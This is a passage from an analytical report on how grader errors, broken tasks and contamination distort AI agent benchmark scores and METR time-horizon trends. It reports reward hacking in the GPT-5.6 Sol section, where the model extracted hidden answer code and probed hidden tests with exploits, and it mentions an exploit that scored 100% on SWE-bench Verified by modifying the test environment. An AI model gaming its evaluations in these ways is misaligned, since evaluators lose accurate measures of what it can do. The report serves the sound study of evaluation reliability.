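Zhu and colleagues' correction depends on the first assumption. This agent has about three times as many passes as fails, so reversing the same share of each turns more passes into fails than fails into passes, and the score falls. The second assumption applies the error rate to tasks the agent really did or didn't solve, as in the score formula given earlier. The agent really solved most tasks, so the grader produces more false fails than false passes, and the true rate is higher than the score. The third assumption rules out false passes, which raises the estimate further.

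The 6.3% score of T5-Base, a small model at the bottom of the leaderboard, helps to choose between them. If the grader passed 11.65% of unsolved tasks, no agent should score below that, so the second formula gives T5-Base an impossible success rate of about −7%. The first formula gives it 16.5%, but the grader would then have to have rejected about two thirds of T5-Base's correct answers, although only 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. The third assumption fits best, because a wrong query rarely produces the same result as a wrong reference.

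A faulty reference can also let a wrong answer pass, when an agent makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took 100 random tasks from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that had errors, and reran 16 agents. On average, 16.4 tasks per agent changed from fail to pass and 8.0 from pass to fail, so the average score rose by about 8 points.

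The effect differed widely between agents. Twelve rose and four fell. One agent, CHESS, went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The agents that had been first and second lost accuracy and dropped to seventh and eleventh. Applying the same correction to every score would therefore have been wrong for many agents. Jin and colleagues reworded some questions as well as fixing references, so part of the change comes from clearer tasks. With only 100 tasks, small differences in rank may also be due to chance.

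The estimate of 11.65% was probably too low as well. Jin and colleagues found errors in 52.8% of the tasks in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection of 498 development tasks, although they counted ambiguous questions as errors.

### False fails and false passes in newer audits

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In these benchmarks, agents use websites or desktop software. Two language models reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on.

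The failure verdict was wrong in 15.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The grader rejected a successful attempt in 10.7% of cases, and the task was broken in another 4.7%. The rate of wrong verdicts was 21.7% on WebArena and zero on WorkArena, which checks records in business software. Each benchmark had only about two dozen attempts in the sample. In one WebArena task, an agent correctly listed the five books the question asked for but was marked as failing.

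These percentages are shares of failures, so their effect on a score depends on how often an agent fails. An agent that scores 60% fails 40 of every 100 tasks. If 15.3% of those failing verdicts were wrong, its score would be at most 6 points too low. The score of an agent at 20% would be at most 12 points too low. False passes could cancel some or all of this error, but Dong and colleagues did not sample successes.

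Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, looked for errors in both directions. They gave the official graders of six newer benchmarks attempts that they had built to be right or wrong, such as a reference solution with one step missing. The graders were more often too lenient than too strict:

- DeepSWE is a set of long software tasks. On 36 of 106 tasks, the grader gave full marks to a reference solution with one block of changes removed.
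- Agents' Last Exam covers professional work. On 27 of 82 tasks, the grader accepted a wrong attempt or rejected a correct one. One grader gave full marks when a program assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer".
- On 33 of 146 tasks from τ²-bench, the grader rejected a do-nothing agent but accepted at least one attempt that was slightly wrong. On another 23, doing nothing earned full marks.
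- MCP-Atlas uses a model as its judge. The judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when it read the same answer twice, and it rejected 47 correct paraphrases.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues could test 33 tasks. The official tests rejected 89 of the altered solutions and wrongly accepted 10. This shows mistakes the graders can miss, but real agents may make different ones, so the results cannot be converted into leaderboard points.

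### Automated auditing

Checking tasks by hand is slow, so several groups now use language models instead. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which compares a task's instructions, reference solution and grader. It found 12 problems in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors confirmed, some of which made tasks impossible. An audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15.

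In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar tool to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The tool flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 20.6% for agent and tool-use benchmarks and 14.1% for coding benchmarks. Many of the other benchmarks consist only of questions.

The tool's flags can be wrong. When people reviewed 56 of the major problems it flagged, they fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partial matches. The tool also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed repairs for 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues counted 21 separate problems in those tasks, excluding routine fixes, and their tool fully identified 14 of them.

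Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Removing any group of tasks that agents often fail raises the average, whether the tasks are broken or just hard, so the original scores were not necessarily too low by that much. The risk of flagging tasks that are just hard is greater when the auditing model reads records of failed attempts, as it did in part of this study. Wang and colleagues tested whether failed attempts explained the extra problems the model found and concluded that they did not. Even so, a task with a real flaw can also be harder than average.

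### What the checklist missed

Later work contradicts Zhu and colleagues, who gave SWE-bench Verified full marks for task validity, found no vulnerabilities and judged its evaluation process secure. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on the benchmark without solving any tasks, because the grader ran its tests in an environment that the agent's code could modify. Human reviewers also fully confirmed 23 of 25 major problems that Wang and colleagues' tool had found in the benchmark, and OpenAI has since stopped using it.

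Part of the problem is the checklist's criteria. SWE-bench Verified earned points because each task comes with a human-written fix that passes the tests, which shows that the tests accept at least one correct solution but not that they would accept a different one. The benchmark also received a point for having humans check its tests, even though the reason recorded for that point is that the benchmark's paper mentions no such check.

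Zhu and colleagues use τ-bench's do-nothing problem as their main example of poor task validity, but τ-bench satisfied all ten task-validity items. The problem lowered only its outcome-validity mark, so a reader who checked the task-validity mark alone would have missed it.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and that their findings describe the benchmarks at the time. Some have since changed, but repairs often leave faults behind. Dong and colleagues reviewed OSWorld attempts from OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version, and 10 of the 57 failure verdicts were still wrong. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. All 23 of the τ²-bench tasks that reward an agent for doing nothing are airline tasks, where Zhu and colleagues had found the same problem in the original τ-bench. SWE-bench Verified was also a repair. For it, 93 developers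 screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, but they missed the 26 with weak tests that Yu and colleagues later found.

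## What the errors do to trend lines of agent capability

Forecasters care less about any one score than about how fast scores rise. A flawed benchmark can still show roughly how fast agents improve if its errors stay the same, but the trend can be badly misleading if they change.

### Constant error rates

If the false-pass rate *a* and the false-fail rate *b* stay fixed, a trend line of reported scores starts too high and rises too slowly. With *a* = 10% and *b* = 5%, a true gain of 20 points a year appears as a gain of 17. The direction is still right because better agents get higher scores.

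Near the lowest and highest possible scores, here 10% and 95%, the trend line hides most of the relative progress. An agent that improves from 1% to 10% solves ten times as many tasks, but its score rises only 1.7-fold, from 10.9% to 18.5%.

False fails have a similar effect near the top of the scale. Suppose the true success rate rises from 90% to 99%. The odds of success (the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks) rise 11-fold, from 9 to 99. The reported score rises from 86.5% to 94.2%, which is only a 2.5-fold increase in the odds. Progress seems to slow as agents approach the ceiling, even if it continues at the same pace.

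### Error rates that change

Changing error rates can create progress on paper or hide real progress, as these two invented cases show.

| Case | True success rate | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents learn to exploit the grader | 60%, unchanged | 10% → 30% | 5%, unchanged | 61% → 69% |
| Tasks break as they age | 60% → 70% | 10%, unchanged | 5% → 15% | 61% → 62.5% |

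Ageing affects benchmarks such as OSWorld that depend on live websites. Contamination doesn't change the rate of false passes or false fails when an agent remembers a correct repair, but it reduces false fails when the agent remembers a detail that the tests require and the instruction omits.

Correcting a growth rate requires the false positive rate a and the false negative rate b at both ends of the trend, for the agents of each period. The two central studies don't provide these by themselves. Zhu and colleagues measured each benchmark's errors at one time, and often with a do-nothing agent or a possible exploit. Suppose a score rises from 44% to 61%. If a stayed at 10% and b at 5%, the true success rate rose from 40% to 60%. If a rose to 30% while b stayed at 5%, the true rate reached only 48%. Error rates measured at one time aren't enough to determine which happened.

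Kapoor and colleagues' results have the same limitation. They show that simple retries could match complex agents in 2024, but not how much of the growth in scores since then comes from larger budgets. Working that out would require the cost per task for every point on the trend line.

### SWE-bench Verified near its ceiling

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were causing the slowdown. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

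Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair. In 18.8%, they checked for functions not requested in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which is not named in the bug report, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

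The 59.4% figure is the share of flawed tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, which were those o3 often failed. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Any impossible tasks must be among the 138, because o3 consistently solved the other 362, though the tests for those may be too weak. Epoch AI put the share of flawed tasks lower, at 5% to 10%.

If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and a score of 80.9% would be close to the maximum. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, more than the 6.0-point rise in the top score over six months. Flawed tasks could therefore account for the whole rise, although the audit does not show that they did.

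OpenAI suspected contamination. In one task, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of Django, the software it was repairing. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, to see what they remembered:

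- GPT-5.2-Chat reproduced the repair for one task from a fragment of its description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and repair, including the exact line numbers.

This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. GPT-5 had the solutions and was used to get the models to reproduce them, and a model that can recite a fix may also be able to work it out. OpenAI also reports evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but does not estimate the effect on scores.

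### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and withdrew the recommendation. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers, five to a task, identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

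Broken tasks on this scale still can't explain the whole rise. An agent that scored 80.3% passed 587 tasks. Even if these included all 249 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 338 of the other 482, or 70%. An agent that scored 23.3% passed 170 tasks, so it passed at most 35% of those 482. The success rate on those 482 tasks therefore at least roughly doubled.

This calculation assumes that the tasks the engineers did not mark as broken are sound, and it does not rule out contamination. In its February audit, OpenAI found that contamination was rarer and milder in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word.

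### METR's time horizon

Percentage scores stop being informative once agents solve nearly every task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures capability by the length of tasks that agents can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take on tasks that the model has an estimated 50% chance of completing, not how long the model can work on its own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

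The suite that METR used until late 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and none took people more than about 30 hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on expert estimates, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

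chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and β = 1, the model has an 80% chance on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks.

Constant grading errors distort a trend in time horizons less than a trend in percentages. If 10% of failures are graded as successes and 5% of successes as failures, the reported success rate reaches 50% when the true rate is 47%, so the estimated horizon is somewhat too long. If the error rates and the steepness of the curve are the same for every model, all horizons are too long by the same factor, and the doubling time is still correct.

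With b = 5%, no model can score above 95% even on the easiest tasks, so the benchmark could not measure a 99% horizon. Even if the maximum score were 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty or wrongly scored.

### Reward hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol

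In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more reward hacking than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected reward hacking | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
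|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting the attempts as failures can make the horizon too short, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and it gives a horizon far beyond 16 hours, the point above which METR calls its measurements unreliable.

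The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule can shift the estimate by about a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol looks roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker than Claude Mythos under the standard method.

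METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of the best existing models. This is a reasonable judgment about one model, but it isn't independent evidence for the trend because it relies partly on the trend.

### Uncertain horizons and a steadier trend

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Its software had penalized steep curves (a technique known as regularization), making all the fitted curves too shallow. This tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, which exaggerated growth. METR reports that the fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling.

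Other reasonable choices matter even more for models near the limit of the task suite. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR examined how several changes affected the estimate:

- Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available reduced it to about 7 hours. The main reason was a handful of research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks.
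- Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved reduced it to 9 hours, although this made the model's record better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve too shallow.
- Correcting for errors in the human times might reduce it by 25% to 40%, but METR considers this very uncertain.

Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the long-run doubling time much less than the time horizons themselves. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

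An error in the latest time horizon distorts a short-term trend much more than a long-term one. Growth from 2 seconds to 12 hours takes about 14.4 doublings. If the final horizon were really 6 hours, there would have been 13.4 doublings, and the doubling time would be only 7% longer. But if horizons seem to have doubled three times in the past year, halving the latest horizon leaves two doublings, and the doubling time rises from four months to six.

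Evidence that progress has recently sped up is therefore weaker than evidence of long-run growth. METR also notes that most of its longer tasks have only estimated human completion times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Stronger professionals may also have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are and could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

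Even if a doubling time is correct, each doubling may not be an equal gain in capability. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data for 26 models and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but warn that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI may change again on longer tasks.

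METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

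### Trends judged by people

People can check whether a trend comes from the automatic grader by comparing its scores with human judgments. METR did this using maintainers' decisions on test-passing code from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, on 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers' acceptance rate was lower than the test score and rose more slowly, with a gap of 9.6 points a year between the two growth rates. The standard error of that gap is 5.5 points, so it falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

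The evidence of a slower trend is also fragile. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three software projects, scikit-learn, the maintainers' rate rose faster than the test score. The maintainers' rate could also rise more slowly in points without the tests becoming less reliable. If maintainers always accepted half of the passing code, their rate would rise half as fast in points but at the same relative pace.

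The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) provides stronger evidence of real progress. Agents attempt real freelance projects, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

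This rise is hard to explain as judging error because the starting score was so low. A reported score can't be lower than the false-pass rate, so the judges wrongly accepted at most about 2.5% of failed projects in 2025. If that rate has not changed, a score of 41.3% means a true success rate of at least 39.8%. Error could explain most of the rise only if the judges had become far more likely to accept bad work, for example because newer agents hide their mistakes better.

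Progress may be slower on work that is hard to check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can verify answers automatically and train models on the results. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.
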